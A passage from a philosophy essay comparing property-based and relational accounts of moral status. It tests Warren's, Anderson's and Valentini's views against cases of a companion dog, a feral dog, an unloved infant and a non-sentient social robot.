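The argument assumes that behaving in the right way is enough to have the two powers. It also assumes that a liberal state should avoid disputed theories of the mind when it decides who is a person. Someone could accept the second assumption and still doubt that frustrating a system's aims matters if the system feels nothing. A chess program aims to win, and nobody wrongs it by beating it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would answer that a chess program can't revise its aims or ask for a justification. That is a real difference, but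 it is hard to see why it matters so much in a system without feelings.

They don't offer the two powers as a complete theory of moral status, and they agree with Rawls that people owe animals compassion. They also don't want to give artificial persons exactly the same rights as humans, because the two would differ in what they need to survive and why they cooperate. They tentatively recommend rethinking what such different kinds of persons would owe each other. Their view is closer to Valentini's than it looks, since a property determines who is a person but not everything that persons owe each other.

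### Four cases

Suppose that sentience is the property that determines who has standing. The two simplest combinations then give these verdicts:

| | Properties give standing, relations give duties | Warren's seven principles |
|---|---|---|
| Companion dog | Same standing as any other dog, but its family owes it care | Higher status than sentience alone would give it |
| Feral dog | Same standing as the companion dog, but often nobody in particular owes it care | Lower status than the companion dog, unless the town counts it as a member |
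| Infant without carers | Standing because she is sentient, whoever loves her | Same basic rights as an adult |
| Social robot with no evidence of sentience | No standing | Perhaps some status, if people treat it as a member |

The views differ most on what an outsider owes the two dogs. Suppose a tourist has a boat during a flood and can rescue only one of them. If relations affect only duties, the dogs have equal claims on him, though he may choose the family's dog for the family's sake. On Warren's principles, the family's dog counts for more in its own right. Valentini would probably agree with Warren about the townspeople, since they owe that dog a fair return for its contribution to their society. She would probably disagree about the tourist, because he belongs to a different society.

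Sentience explains why the infant has the same standing as an infant whose parents love her. But the dogs are sentient too, so sentience doesn't explain why killing her would be worse than killing one of them. Anderson's idea of membership doesn't explain this either, because it concerns who must feed the infant, whereas everyone has a duty not to kill her. Warren's fourth principle gives the verdict most people want by giving all sentient humans the same rights, but it doesn't explain why humans should be special.

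Warren's principles support the robot's moral status less than they seem to. A family that treats the robot as a member might appeal to her principle about mixed communities, though she had animals in mind. They could also ask visitors to respect their view of it. But Lovering quotes Warren's definition, on which a being with moral status counts "because its needs have moral importance in their own right." A robot that feels nothing probably has no such needs, so a visitor who smashed it would wrong only the family.

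### An alternative or a refinement?

A combined view is an alternative to the usual property-based accounts if it allows two beings with the same intrinsic properties to differ in status. Warren's and Anderson's views allow this, and Anderson even writes that "moral considerability is not an intrinsic property of any creature." If special duties are treated as separate from status, Valentini's and Elmore's views don't allow it, so they refine property-based accounts.

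But Warren and Anderson use relations mainly to decide how much a being counts or what it can claim. Anderson gives even rats some protection from cruelty, and on Warren's principles no relationship can remove the protection that sentience gives. Neither shows that a relationship could make it possible to wrong something that has no welfare.

Even the extra status that Warren gives to companions may matter less than it seems. The tourist has never met either dog. If the dogs would suffer equally and have equally good lives ahead of them, it is hard to say what he owes the family's dog that he doesn't owe the other. The family's dog might trust people and swim towards his boat, expecting him to help. That could be a reason to save it first, but the dogs' minds would then no longer be identical.
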